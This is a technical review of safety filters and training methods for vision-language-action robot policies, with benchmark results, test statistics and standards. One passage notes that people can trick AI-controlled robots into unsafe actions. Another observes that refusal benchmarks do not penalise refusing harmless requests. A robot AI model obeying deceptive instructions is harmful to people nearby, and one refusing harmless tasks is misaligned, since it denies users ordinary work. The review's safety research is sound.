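| Unfinished with a collision | 616 | 263 |

The robot left 640 tasks unfinished without the filter and 614 with it, so failure didn't become more common overall. The filter prevented hundreds of collisions, and many of the failures with the filter involved no collision.

The robot finished its task barely more often with the filter, even though it no longer knocked obstacles into its own way. Among the episodes without a collision, it left 9% unfinished without the filter and 29% with it. Part of that increase comes from harder scenes, because the unfiltered policy avoided the obstacle mostly where this was easy, while the filtered one also avoided it in harder scenes. The corrections probably cause the rest.

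VLPSA's results vary more between suites. In the Long suite, it raised the success rate from 39.5% to 53.0%, and nearly all of those successes were free of collisions. In the Object suite, the robot with VLPSA neither hit the obstacle nor finished its task in 56% of episodes, compared with 6% without a filter. AEGIS raised success there to 68.2% under the same rules. AEGIS guards against only one obstacle, whereas VLPSA protects everything it hasn't exempted, so a policy that drifts towards the wrong object has more ways to get stuck under VLPSA.

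Some tasks fail because the filter has the wrong position for an obstacle. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's test with an obstacle that moves 30 cm away, π0.5 completed 67.6% of tasks without a filter. It completed 58.8% with a filter that kept its first estimate of the obstacle's position, because the robot still avoided the place the obstacle had left. When the filter used the obstacle's true motion and the text prompt was also changed, the robot completed 68.6%.

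### Braking along the planned path

Römer and colleagues propose path-consistent safety filtering (PACS), which changes how fast the robot moves along the policy's path but never changes the path itself. PACS uses reachability analysis instead of a barrier function. It checks only one planned motion at a time, so it doesn't need the huge grid of the Hamilton-Jacobi method.

PACS adds up the joint movements in a chunk to get waypoints. It then computes the fastest smooth motion through them within the arm's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk. Up to 1,000 times a second, it takes the next short piece of this motion and adds a stop along the same path. It calculates all the space the arm could occupy during the piece and the stop, and all the space a person could reach in that time. The second calculation allows for the person's maximum speed and acceleration, the sensor delay and the measurement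 error. If the two regions don't overlap, the robot executes the piece. Otherwise it carries out the last stop PACS verified and resumes when the way is clear.

The safety proof is by induction. The robot begins a piece of motion only if PACS has already verified a stop that can follow it, so a safe stop is always available.

For tasks that involve touching people, PACS allows contact if the robot's kinetic energy is below a limit. The limit is 0.265 joules for a hand that can move away, 0.014 joules for a hand the robot could trap, and 0.001 joules for an eye. If the moving parts have an effective mass of 3 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of about 42, 10 and 2.6 cm/s.

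The method works only if slowing the robot doesn't disrupt the policy. Römer and colleagues therefore gave their policies camera images and joint angles but not speeds, so a policy receives almost the same input at a given position whether the robot has braked or is moving at full speed.

The PACS experiments used a Franka FR3 robot, with 30 runs per condition. In the handover task the robot took blocks from a person's hand, and in the feeding task it put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. SmolVLA is a small vision-language-action model (VLA), and the diffusion policies are networks trained for a single task.

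| Task | Policy | Success, no filter | Success, PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Diffusion policy | 77% | 80% |
| Handover | Diffusion policy | 100% | 97% |
| Handover | SmolVLA | 77% | 80% |
| Feeding | Diffusion policy | 63% | 63% |

PACS hardly changed how often the robot succeeded, but it eliminated safety violations, which occurred in every run without it. In the sorting task, the robot violated the constraint whenever it moved while a collision was possible, even if it hit nothing.

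PACS completed 69% of simulated tasks with a ball moving over the table, while the barrier-function filter completed only 4%. The same software with its safety check turned off completed 70%. The 4% is far below any success rate for a barrier filter on SafeLIBERO, so it may reflect this filter and set-up more than the general approach.

The two filters also define safety differently. When a person's hand approaches, a barrier condition that accounts for the hand's motion may require the robot to retreat, which takes it off its path. PACS only requires the robot to stop before contact is possible.

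The formal guarantee still holds if tracking and measurement errors stay within their assumed bounds and people don't exceed the assumed speed and acceleration. PACS needs only the finished chunks, so a developer can use it without access to the model's weights or code. But PACS cannot steer the robot around obstacles. If a wine bottle stands on the planned path, the robot stops in front of it and waits until someone moves the bottle or the policy changes its plan. Römer and colleagues leave handling such obstacles to future work. On SafeLIBERO, where many obstacles block the path, PACS would probably prevent collisions but leave the robot stuck.

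*PC-Diffuser* (2026) applies the same idea to driving, with a barrier function. Its filter keeps the planned steering angle δ_nom and changes only the acceleration a:

minimise (a − a_nom)² over a, subject to ∇h·(f + g[a, δ_nom]) ≥ −α(h) for each relevant road user

The car then slows down on its planned path instead of drifting into the next lane. The barrier guarantee still holds whenever this program has a solution, and the filter needs only the planner's output. But keeping the steering fixed rules out some safe commands. If someone steps out too close for the car to brake in time, only a swerve could avoid them, and the program has no solution.

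### Correcting a whole chunk

An action chunk contains information about where the robot is going, which a filter that checks one action at a time doesn't use. When Römer and colleagues gave PACS single actions instead of chunks, its success rate in simulation fell from 69% to 41%.

A barrier-function filter can use the chunk by correcting all its actions together. Let B_j be the hand's clearance after action j, minus a safety margin, and let δ be the list of corrections. For a chunk of H actions, the filter solves

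minimise ‖δ‖² over δ, subject to B_j ≥ (1 − γ)B_{j−1} for j = 1, …, H

This is the barrier condition in discrete steps, with γ between 0 and 1. Suppose the hand has to be 5 cm further left by the tenth action. A single 5 cm correction at the end has a squared size of 25, while the squared sizes of ten 0.5 cm corrections total 2.5. The program therefore starts the detour early and spreads it out, so each action stays close to the one the policy proposed.

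If the filter does this after the model has finished the chunk, it needs no access to the model. The guarantee then covers the predicted positions, but only if the arm follows them and the obstacles don't move. At 20 actions a second, a chunk of ten lasts half a second, and a person's hand moving at 1.5 m/s travels 75 cm in that time. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks that could expose this weakness, with objects that move on the table and human hands that move while holding objects. A second filter running at the robot's control rate could respond to these movements, but its corrections would again take the robot off the planned path.

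*SafeFlowMatcher* corrects whole paths in a similar way. A generative planner first produces a path without interference, and a barrier-function program then refines it. The abstract claims certified safety. According to English and colleagues, however, SafeFlowMatcher is a motion planner trained for each task, so the result doesn't show how a general VLA would respond.

### Correcting the chunk while the model generates it

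English and colleagues correct the draft chunk after every step of flow matching, while the model is still turning noise into actions. They add up the draft's velocities to predict where the hand would be after each of the ten actions, then check the discrete barrier condition along that path. If the draft violates the condition, they solve the chunk-level program above and add the corrections to the draft. The network receives the corrected draft at the next step and can adapt the rest of the movement to it. With ten actions and three directions, the program has 30 unknowns, and solving it takes less than a millisecond.

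With γ set to 0.9, the hand may lose up to 90% of its remaining clearance in one action. The clearance could shrink from 10 cm to 1 cm in a twentieth of a second. The barrier hardly slows the approach, so the method's advantage over an ordinary filter comes mostly from looking ahead.

In the SafeLIBERO setting without rotation, the method completed 81.6% of tasks, compared with 68.1% for AEGIS. The difference was largest in the Long suite, where the method completed 76.8% and AEGIS 43.8%. English and colleagues explain that a robot in these tasks passes the obstacles repeatedly, so an ordinary filter's corrections accumulate and take the policy further from its training data.

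The robot also took longer, averaging 300 steps per episode compared with 262 for AEGIS. In the Object suite, the averages were 306 and 201. English and colleagues suggest that more cautious paths around obstacles contributed, but they attribute the delay mainly to the policy, which sometimes output neutral actions when its sensor input was uninformative.

These step counts suggest that the new method had more time than AEGIS. The AEGIS scores appear to come from Hu and colleagues' tests, which had a limit of 300 steps in the Object suite. An average of 306 is impossible under that limit, and in one Object scenario the new method averaged 484. English and colleagues may instead have counted steps differently. If the limits did differ, a robot that waits and then finishes at step 400 would count as a success in one test and a failure in the other. The new method also received exact obstacle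 positions. For both reasons, the 13-percentage-point gain in success is probably too high an estimate of what correction during generation achieves.

Part of the formal guarantee still holds because the method makes its last correction after the last generation step, so the network can't undo it. If the solver succeeds, every predicted position in the finished chunk satisfies the condition. However, the program isn't convex, so the solver may fail even when a solution exists, and the published algorithm doesn't specify what to do then. The guarantee also covers only the hand, and it doesn't extend to the motion between predicted positions.

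The distance formula is another weak point. It measures the gap along the line between the centres of the hand and the obstacle, which can be longer than the shortest gap. For example, the hand has semi-axes of 6 cm and 12 cm. If a ball of radius 4 cm is centred 9 cm from the hand's centre along each of these axes, the formula gives a gap of 1.1 cm, but the true gap is about 0.6 cm. The method's 1 cm safety margin has to cover this error.

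*Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching* also changes the generation process of a VLA, but it combines all the barriers into one with a log-sum-exponential function. The usual form is

h = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κh₁) + … + e^(−κh_n))

Here h₁ to h_n are the separate barriers, and κ is a positive constant. The combined value is smooth and never larger than the smallest barrier, so keeping it positive keeps all of them positive. However, the robot has to keep a little more distance from obstacles. With two obstacles, both 5 cm away, and κ = 1 per cm, the combined value is 4.3 cm.

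The paper's abstract describes its safety guarantees as formal. Any guarantee about generation covers the plan, and it covers the robot's motion only if the arm follows the plan and the scene doesn't change during the chunk. *Safe Flow Matching* (2025), an earlier motion planner that uses barrier functions inside flow matching, also states its guarantee for the generated trajectory.

All of these methods need access to the model's intermediate steps. A developer with the weights and code can change the generation loop, but a customer who receives only finished action chunks from a cloud model can't. The methods also depend on how the model generates actions, so a VLA that outputs actions as text tokens would need a different method.

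The network in these VLA methods still hasn't been trained on corrected drafts, so it may adapt badly to them. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) addresses this by applying the same constraint during training and generation. Its operator rescales each flow update with a formula and adds no network to the model. Developers can add the operator to a pretrained model, but they have to train the model further so that the network learns with the constraint in place.

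## Should safety be trained into the model, enforced outside it, or both?

Nearly every filter described so far corrects a policy that learned its task without one. Some researchers prefer to train the policy itself so that it rarely proposes dangerous actions. Others argue that no amount of training can replace a separate check. Still others train the policy and the check to work together.

### A price on every violation

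Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, train safety in with constrained reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot tries a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned reward. SafeVLA keeps a second score, the cost, which rises by 1 with each violation of a safety rule. The rules cover five kinds of trouble: getting stuck in corners, hitting objects that have left the camera's view, damaging fragile things near the target, knocking down something balanced on an edge, and touching dangerous equipment such as a hot stove. The training problem is

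maximise J_r(θ) over θ, subject to J_c(θ) ≤ b

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, J_r is the expected total reward in an episode, J_c is the expected total cost, and b is a limit that the developer sets. To solve this, the method turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

min over λ ≥ 0, max over θ, of J_r(θ) − λ(J_c(θ) − b)

The multiplier λ sets the penalty for each unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy with λ fixed and adjusting λ, which rises while the average cost is above b and falls while it is below. Suppose λ is 2 and a shortcut past a vase earns 1.5 extra reward but knocks the vase over half the time, with a cost of 1 each time. The expected penalty is 1, so the policy learns to take the shortcut. If the average cost stays above the limit, λ keeps rising, and once it passes 3 the expected penalty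 exceeds the extra reward.

Zhang and colleagues started from SPOC, a small model that controls a one-armed wheeled robot and was trained by imitation in simulation. They compared SafeVLA with FLaRe, a method that uses reinforcement learning to maximize task reward alone.

| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Average cost, FLaRe | Average cost, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
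| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and fetch an object | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

SafeVLA cut the total cost, a measure of unsafe behaviour, by 84%, and the robot also succeeded slightly more often. SafeVLA also kept the cost low in scenes where almost no attempt could succeed, averaging 2.2 compared with 71.7 for FLaRe. It was more sensitive to changes in appearance. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the colours in the scenes, SafeVLA's average cost rose from 1.9 to 3.1 for finding objects and from 0.4 to 1.8 for picking them up.

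They also ran the picking task on a physical two-armed robot, using a separate perception system to locate objects. Their videos show the robot avoiding obstacles, but they report no failure rate.

### What an average allows

Zhang and colleagues set the limit b for the object-finding task at 20% of FLaRe's cost, or about 2.3. A policy meets this limit if it breaks a rule twice in every episode, or if it behaves perfectly in 99 episodes and commits 200 violations in the hundredth. A barrier condition applies at every step of every episode, so good behaviour elsewhere can't make up for a collision.

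The total is also discounted, so later violations count for less. With SafeVLA's discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 200 counts about 13% as much as one at the start. But when a robot carries a glass across a room, the last few steps are no less dangerous than the first.

Setting b to zero would in principle forbid every violation, since costs are never negative and so can't cancel out. But a policy that is still exploring almost always has some cost, so λ would keep rising until the penalty outweighed the reward. Even a policy that reached zero cost would have done so only in the episodes sampled during training. Hu and colleagues, who built AEGIS, make the related objection that this kind of training treats safety as a soft objective, and nothing enforces a boundary when the robot runs.

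A barrier function needs accurate positions and a formula for the hazard, whereas SafeVLA learns from camera images and needs only a simulator that can detect a violation after it happens. For a hazard like a toppled knife, detecting the violation in simulation is much easier than writing a barrier function.

In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) try to reduce the trade-off between task reward and safety during training. They train a critic, similar to the one in a latent safety filter, to estimate whether the robot can still avoid a violation. When the estimate is high enough, the policy learns from task reward alone; otherwise, training ignores the reward and pushes the action towards safety. A vision-language model scores each image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is, and one safe-or-unsafe label per episode calibrates the scores, so nobody has to label individual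 moments.

Tayal and Nambi's most relevant test uses OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA built on a language model with 7 billion parameters. In simulation, an arm had to reach a target without touching an upright cylinder. It succeeded in 10% of episodes after training without a safety term, 34% with SafeVLA's method and 45% with ShieldVLA. Constrained training can therefore improve a large pretrained model's results, but even with ShieldVLA, more than half of the episodes ended in a safety violation or an unfinished task. A single cylinder is also about the easiest obstacle to describe with a barrier function. ShieldVLA doesn't use its critic at run time, so nothing checks the final policy's commands. Tayal and Nambi have not yet tested it on a physical robot.

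As the number of tasks grows, this approach needs more simulated scenes that contain the right hazards. When Zhang and colleagues trained in simple rooms without their five kinds of hazard, the robot averaged 5.0 safety violations per episode while finding an object, instead of 1.9. They also tested five rules not used in training, and violations fell from 11.1 per episode with FLaRe to 0.5. But the original rules already covered at least 95% of the incidents under each new rule, so this result is weak evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar hazards.

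Each new rule also adds computation, because it requires another training run. SafeVLA's runs took 15 to 25 million steps on eight H100 graphics cards, for a model far smaller than π0. Tayal and Nambi add that their critic needs data from near the boundary between safe and unsafe states, which is hard to get when accidents are rare. *SafeDojo* trains the policy in a video world model, which predicts the harm an action would cause without a real collision, but the policy learns only about accidents that the world model can predict.

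### Learning from 19,664 safe demonstrations

The other way to train safety into the model is to show it safe examples. Cui and colleagues tested how well this works with LIBERO-Safety, a simulated benchmark released in June 2026 with 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. Recording that many by hand would take too long, so a person specifies only a few key poses for each task, such as the grasp and the release. A motion planner called CuRobo uses the exact position of every object to compute a collision-free path through those poses, and people then screen the results. This takes 1.8 minutes of human work per task, compared with 7.4 minutes for steering the robot by hand, and one set of poses produces hundreds of demonstrations.

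The benchmark has five suites:

- grasping objects by a safe part
- working alongside a person
- avoiding clutter on a table
- avoiding a human hand that holds an object in mid-air
- recognising dangerous instructions

The five suites each have three levels of five tasks, for 75 tasks in all. The demonstrations cover the first two levels of the four physical suites. The third level of these suites tests variations that are not in the demonstrations, with new object orientations for grasping, new wordings for work with people, new obstacle shapes for the table, and new hand positions for mid-air avoidance.

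Cui and colleagues fine-tuned eight VLAs on the demonstrations. An episode counts as a success only if the robot completes the task without breaking a safety constraint, which may limit force or forbid contact. These are the success rates on the third level.

| Model | Grasping | Working with people | Table clutter | Hands in mid-air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 4.0% | 0.7% | 12.7% | 0.0% |
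| OpenVLA-OFT | 1.3% | 68.7% | 40.0% | 42.7% |
| π0 | 11.3% | 20.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| π0.5 | 35.3% | 83.3% | 56.7% | 51.3% |
| UniVLA | 10.7% | 22.0% | 34.7% | 19.3% |
| VLA-JEPA | 16.7% | 59.3% | 49.3% | 46.7% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 13.3% | 68.0% | 48.0% | 49.3% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 19.3% | 73.3% | 52.7% | 50.0% |

π0.5 did best in every suite. Its high score for working with people is weak evidence of safety under new conditions, because only the wording of the instruction was new. In grasping, its success rate fell from 78.7% at the first level to 35.3% at the third. With unfamiliar obstacles and hand positions it fell by no more than four points, so what it had learned about avoidance carried over to new shapes fairly well.

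Training on safe demonstrations seems to make the models much safer. Without fine-tuning, π0.5 collided in 75.7% of episodes, and after fine-tuning on demonstrations without obstacles it still collided in 60.3%. After training on the safe demonstrations, it collided in 2.7% of episodes with familiar table clutter and 10.0% with unfamiliar hands. The comparison is rough because these figures may come from different suites, but the gap is large. When Cui and colleagues removed the obstacles, the model moved straight to the target, so it hadn't simply memorised detours.

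Even so, the network trained to imitate the planner's paths didn't keep the planner's guarantee. In the test with unfamiliar hands, the planner had no collisions and completed 87% of tasks, while the network collided in one episode out of ten and completed 51%. Nearly 39% of the network's episodes ended in neither success nor a collision. Cui and colleagues found that the robot often hesitated, swung back and forth, moved its arm into a position it couldn't leave, or picked up the wrong object. A policy trained to avoid collisions can evidently get stuck much as a filtered one does.

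Increasing the demonstrations per task from 50 to 500 reduced the rate of collisions with unfamiliar hands only from 12.7% to 10.0% for π0.5 and from 20.0% to 11.7% for OpenVLA-OFT. The test protocol implies about 150 episodes per figure, so the π0.5 difference is only about four episodes. If every tenfold increase cut the rate by the same proportion as it did for OpenVLA-OFT, reaching 1% would take roughly 20 million demonstrations per task. Two points can't establish such a trend, but they give no reason to expect that demonstrations alone will make collisions very rare.

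The fifth suite tests judgement without movement. Two models built for reasoning about robot tasks, RoboBrain2.0 and RynnBrain-CoP, were given an image and an instruction and had to decide whether the robot should refuse. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80% of openly destructive instructions, 40% of those with a hidden physical danger and 20% of those whose danger depended on subtle context. RynnBrain-CoP refused 56%, 72% and 36% respectively. Neither model was trained on LIBERO-Safety, so the scores reflect general pretraining. Refusal rates don't penalise a model for refusing harmless requests.

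For a demonstration on a real arm, Cui and colleagues added a chunk-level barrier filter to π0 rather than relying on training alone. The arm knocked over a bottle without the filter, but went around the bottle and completed the task with it.

### Two gates outside the model

In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026), Kim, Chen and colleagues argue that safety needs its own authority outside the model. They divide safety into three parts. Action safety covers physical limits, such as collisions, joint angles and force. Decision safety, which includes semantic safety, concerns whether an action makes sense in context. Human-centred safety concerns whether people find the robot predictable and can trust it, which may change as they get used to it.

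Kim and colleagues argue against a single end-to-end solution partly because catastrophes are rare in robot recordings, which leaves a network with the fewest training examples of the most important cases. Homes and expectations also change after training, and a network that combines every safety rule is hard to update or verify one rule at a time. If it makes a mistake, nothing checks its commands before they reach the motors. The researchers accept that training improves typical behaviour, but regard a check that the model can't bypass as a separate requirement.

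They are just as critical of relying on one filter. A collision filter can't recognize that handing someone a knife blade-first is dangerous, and a language model that can is too slow to stop a moving arm. Their design therefore uses monitors and two gates. The decision gate checks a plan before the robot starts and can reject it or ask the user for clarification. The action gate checks every command as the robot moves, and a barrier-function filter could serve as this gate.

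Separate gates can interfere with each other. Suppose a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule about hot objects near children would reject the plan, and the robot would stop, still holding the pan. Kim and colleagues would instead have the monitor turn the danger into a region that the action gate can enforce, such as a 1 m zone around the child instead of the 0.3 m that collision avoidance requires. The robot could then slow down, go around the child and put the pan somewhere else. The decision gate would stop it only if the action gate found no safe way to continue.

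The design is a proposal, and the pan example is a thought experiment. The review behind the design shows that each existing method misses some kind of danger. This supports using several methods today, but it doesn't prove that no single system could ever cover every kind of danger, so "necessary" in the title is too strong for the argument.

Making the guardrail independent of the robot's model is also hard. Kim and colleagues want the two to share no parameters or training objectives, and as little training data as possible. KNOWS falls short of this because it reads its target from the VLA's attention. A separate vision-language model is more independent, but Kim and colleagues concede that large models often learn from overlapping data and may make the same mistakes.

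*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, April 2026) gives another reason for outside protection, which is that people can trick AI-controlled robots into unsafe actions, so the robots need layered guardrails that take context into account. The layers matter because each covers something different. A deceptive instruction doesn't change the measured distance to a glass, so a collision filter still works, but that filter can't recognise that the task itself is harmful.

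Enforcing safety outside the model lets developers apply a new rule to any policy without retraining, which helps when they replace their models every few months. But experts then have to write and test constraints and monitors for more and more situations. False alarms also add up. If five monitors each wrongly stop 2% of safe tasks, and their errors are independent, the robot loses almost 10% of those tasks. The action gate has been built for large pretrained models, and VLPSA and other filters have run with π0.5 on real arms. The complete design, with monitors for all three kinds of safety, has been proposed but not built.

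### A safety layer behind the policy

Tölle and colleagues, whose air-hockey robot broke its constraints despite safe demonstrations, combined those demonstrations with a safety layer called ATACOM. It starts from constraints of the form g(s) ≤ 0, where s is the robot's state, and adds a slack variable μ ≥ 0 to each:

g(s) + μ = 0

The slack μ measures how much room is left. If a joint may turn to 90 degrees and is at 80, μ is 10. The combinations of s and μ that satisfy the equation form a surface, and ATACOM converts every action into a movement along it. Turning the joint one degree further uses up one degree of slack. The closer the slack is to zero, the more slowly it can shrink, which has much the same effect as the barrier condition.

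The method needs the robot's exact state, a control-affine model of its motion, and smooth formulas for the constraints. In the air-hockey test, Octo output a velocity for the tool, standard geometry converted it into joint speeds, and ATACOM corrected those speeds. The policy received the puck's position and velocity as numbers, so the test avoided most of the perception problem.

The expert demonstrations were collected without ATACOM, and the researchers attached it to Octo without training the model to work with it. Skipping that training saves computation, but an expert still has to write the constraints for each new setting. Octo is also much smaller than π0, so the test shows that safe data and a safety layer can work together but doesn't show that the combination scales.

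### Training through the filter

Developers can also put the filter inside the network during training, as a differentiable barrier layer. For a single constraint a·u ≥ b, where a and b come from the barrier condition, the safe action u* is

u* = u_nom + max(0, b − a·u_nom) a/‖a‖²

This formula shows how a small change in the proposed action u_nom affects u*, except at the exact point where the constraint becomes active. For a quadratic program with several constraints, software calculates this effect from the equations that define the optimum. Training can then use the result to adjust the policy according to what the robot would actually do.

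Training through the filter can leave the network proposing unsafe speeds. Suppose the hand is 5 cm from the glass, where the filter limits its approach to 0.3 m/s. If the demonstration also approaches at 0.3 m/s, the loss is zero whether the network proposes 0.5 m/s or 5 m/s, because the filter reduces both to 0.3 m/s, so training does not teach the network to slow down. If the cameras later fail to detect the glass, the filter no longer limits the speed, and the robot executes the network's command unchanged. Adding a penalty on the size of the correction, ‖u* − u_nom‖², pushes the network toward proposing safe speeds itself.

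Reinforcement learning with the filter active lets the policy practise from the positions where corrections leave the robot, which is experience that ordinary demonstrations lack. The large model and the simulator would need far more computation than the filter. At VLPSA's 8.5 ms per step, filtering 15 million steps would take about 35 hours, or a little over an hour with 32 filters running in parallel.

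A less demanding option is to record the filter's corrections and train the policy to imitate them, but the corrections have to be chosen selectively. When a filter stops the hand in front of a wide box, for example, the recorded correction is to stand still, and a policy that imitates it learns to get stuck even without the filter. Corrections from episodes in which the robot went on to finish its task are more useful but harder to collect.

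For VLAs, training on filter corrections is still mainly a proposal. Kim and colleagues call for models that learn to stop proposing actions the gates will reject. ActSafeGuard, which trains a model with its constraint in place, is closer to a barrier layer. All of these methods need computation for training and constraints from experts, so they share some of the drawbacks of the other two approaches.

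Training the policy on the filter's output also makes the policy's errors less independent of the filter's. Suppose a policy proposes a dangerous action in 10% of episodes and the filter misses 10% of dangerous actions. If the errors are unrelated, a dangerous action gets past the filter in 1% of episodes. But a policy trained on the filter's corrections learns to avoid only what the filter can detect. If the filter never detects clear glass, the policy receives no corrections near it, and the policy's remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones the filter misses. Developers could reduce this problem by using one perception system for the filter in training and a different one for the filter on the robot.

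## What would it take to trust such a filter around people?

A safety claim for a filtered robot has to combine a proof with measurements. The barrier theorem guarantees that the controller keeps the robot in the safe set as long as the theorem's assumptions hold. Only tests can show how often those assumptions hold in a real kitchen, with a real camera and a child who moves unpredictably.

### What is left for the tests

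Agarwal and Raghunathan list the assumptions behind their multi-link shield and where the real system departs from them. A safety claim for the shield would require measuring each of these departures.

| The proof assumes | The shield does this instead | Tests would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The obstacle doesn't move | Updates its position every fifth control step | How far obstacles move between updates |
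| Exact position and shape | Fits an ellipsoid to depth images | Errors of the fit in the rooms where the robot will work |
| Continuous correction | Holds each command for about 50 ms | How far h can fall in that time |
| The arm moves as modelled | Predicts the forearm's motion from the hand's command | Difference between predicted and actual motion |
| The program has a solution | Executes the unfiltered command if there is none | How often this happens near people |

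As a result, the filter certifies the barrier condition at each control step only for the obstacle's latest estimated position. Agarwal and Raghunathan suggest strengthening the guarantee with bounds on perception error, a condition for commands that stay fixed between updates, and a term for the obstacle's velocity. These extensions would replace some assumptions with weaker ones that would still need testing. Adding a velocity term, for example, would require testing how accurately the robot measures the speed of a child's hand.

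If the theorem applies, the robot can hit a protected object only when at least one assumption fails. The probability of a collision is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities that each assumption fails, even if the failures tend to occur together. For example, if three assumptions need testing and each fails in at most 1 of 30,000 tasks, collisions occur in at most 1 of 10,000 tasks.

Engineers can check each assumption with whatever equipment is cheapest, such as recorded images for camera error and a test stand for the brakes, without putting anyone near the arm. They also learn more from each trial than from a collision test, which shows only whether the arm hit something. If the margin is 30 mm, for example, a camera test shows whether the error was 5 mm or 29 mm.

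The sum covers only hazards for which the filter has a constraint, so it may leave out water poured over a laptop.

### How many clean episodes are enough?

Suppose a filter gets through n test episodes without a failure. If each episode fails independently with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance is 5%:

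(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. The formula gives these bounds:

| Episodes without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 1,600 | 0.19% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Completing all 1,600 SafeLIBERO episodes without a collision would therefore show that the collision rate is below about 0.19%. A robot with that rate doing 100 tasks a day would have a collision about every five days. No published filter has come close to this, since even VLPSA had a collision in about 140 of the 1,600 episodes.

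At one minute per episode, including the time to reset the scene, 30,000 episodes would take one robot three weeks of running day and night. That is practical for one test kitchen. But at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a fleet of 10,000 robots that each do 100 tasks a day would still have up to 100 failures a day. Most of these might be nudged bottles, but injuries have to be much rarer, so testing for them directly would take far more episodes.

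A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the same claim requires about 47,000 episodes. If the engineers change the filter in response, the old episodes count only if the change could not have affected them.

There is much less evidence from real arms. With the multi-link shield, the SO-101 arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes. By the same kind of calculation, its true contact rate could be as high as 42%. Even if it had made no contact in 16 episodes, the true rate could have been as high as 17%.

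The formula also assumes that the episodes are independent, but SafeLIBERO's 50 repetitions of each of its 32 scenarios differ only slightly. If the repetitions of a scenario always succeeded or failed together, a run with no failures would count as only 32 independent trials, and the bound would be about 9% instead of 0.19%. The actual bound is between the two, so a tester who wants a low bound should add new scenes before more repetitions.

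### A new kitchen or a new model

The bound applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the test episodes. Suppose a filter has passed 30,000 episodes in kitchens without glass doors. If 1 task in 100 in a customer's home takes the arm close to a glass door, and the filter misses the door half the time, it fails in 1 task in 200, which is fifty times the bound.

A new task has a similar effect, because it changes what the arm carries and which objects the filter has to exempt. Conformal error bounds have the same weakness.

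If the VLA is replaced, the theorem still applies because it does not depend on how the policy chooses its actions, but the measured failure rate does not carry over. The new policy may move the arm faster, block the camera's view more often, or reach into corners where the quadratic program has no solution. Developers who release several models a year would have to repeat at least the tests that depend on where the policy takes the robot.

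Kim and colleagues conclude that robots in open-ended settings can't be tested exhaustively, because the combinations of tasks and contexts are effectively unlimited. They call for measures throughout the robot's life, including monitoring during use and recovery after an incident. Data from robots in use could reveal hazards that were absent from the test kitchens. But the robot's log of h won't record a collision with a glass it never detected, so the developer also needs contact sensors or reports from users.

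### What industrial robots measure

Industrial robots avoid many of these problems because their protective functions depend on only a few measured quantities. The main international standard, ISO 10218:2025, has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation. The second part incorporates guidance from the older specification ISO/TS 15066.

The simplest protection is a monitored stop. The robot comes to a standstill before a person enters its area, and a safety function cuts the power if the arm then moves. Speed and separation monitoring lets the robot keep moving while the person is far enough away. In simplified form, the required distance is

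S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + b + C

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r is the robot's speed, t_r is the system's reaction time, t_s is the robot's stopping time, and b is its braking distance. C allows for measurement error and for how far a person can reach in before the sensor responds.

ISO/TS 15066 assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s if the system doesn't measure the person's speed. For an arm that moves at 1 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and reacts within 0.1 seconds, the protective separation distance is 1.31 m plus C. At 0.2 m/s, the distance falls to 0.35 m plus C.

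With power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, but it must keep contact force and pressure below limits for each part of the body. For sustained contact, ISO/TS 15066 lists limits of 140 newtons for the hand and 65 for the face.

None of these functions has to recognise what an object is. A scanner that detects something in the protected area can treat it as a person. But AEGIS depends on a vision-language model, a detector and a fitted ellipsoid all being right, and even VLPSA has to recognise the object it should pick up.

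The two approaches also differ in the reliability engineers can claim. ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related control systems, grades a safety function by its probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Performance level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, means a probability below one in a million. Showing this by failure-free testing alone would take 3 million hours, or about 340 years with one robot. Manufacturers instead calculate the probability from component failure rates, the amount of redundancy, and the share of faults the system detects by itself.

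That calculation works for relays and sensors, which fail at random and at rates manufacturers know. It doesn't work for a vision-language model that mislabels a particular kind of image, because a redundant copy of the model would make the same mistake.

In one of the multi-link shield's tests, the model named the wrong object in 6 of 624 episodes. At ten tasks an hour, that is about one wrong name every ten hours. Most wrong names won't injure anyone, but they occur about 100,000 times as often as a dangerous failure would at a rate of one in a million hours.

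The industrial functions also have shortcomings in a home. A robot that stops whenever someone comes within 1.3 m can't hand over a cup, and a scanner doesn't protect a wine glass. A designer could use rated limits on speed and force to protect people, and a barrier filter to protect the crockery and make contact with people rarer. The claim about bruises and broken bones would then rest on the rated limits. But knives can cut and hot pans can burn people even within those limits, so the designer would again depend on a system that recognises them.

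### What European law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It counts software as a safety component if the software performs a safety function and a company places it on the market independently. A barrier filter sold as a separate product to protect people would fit this definition.

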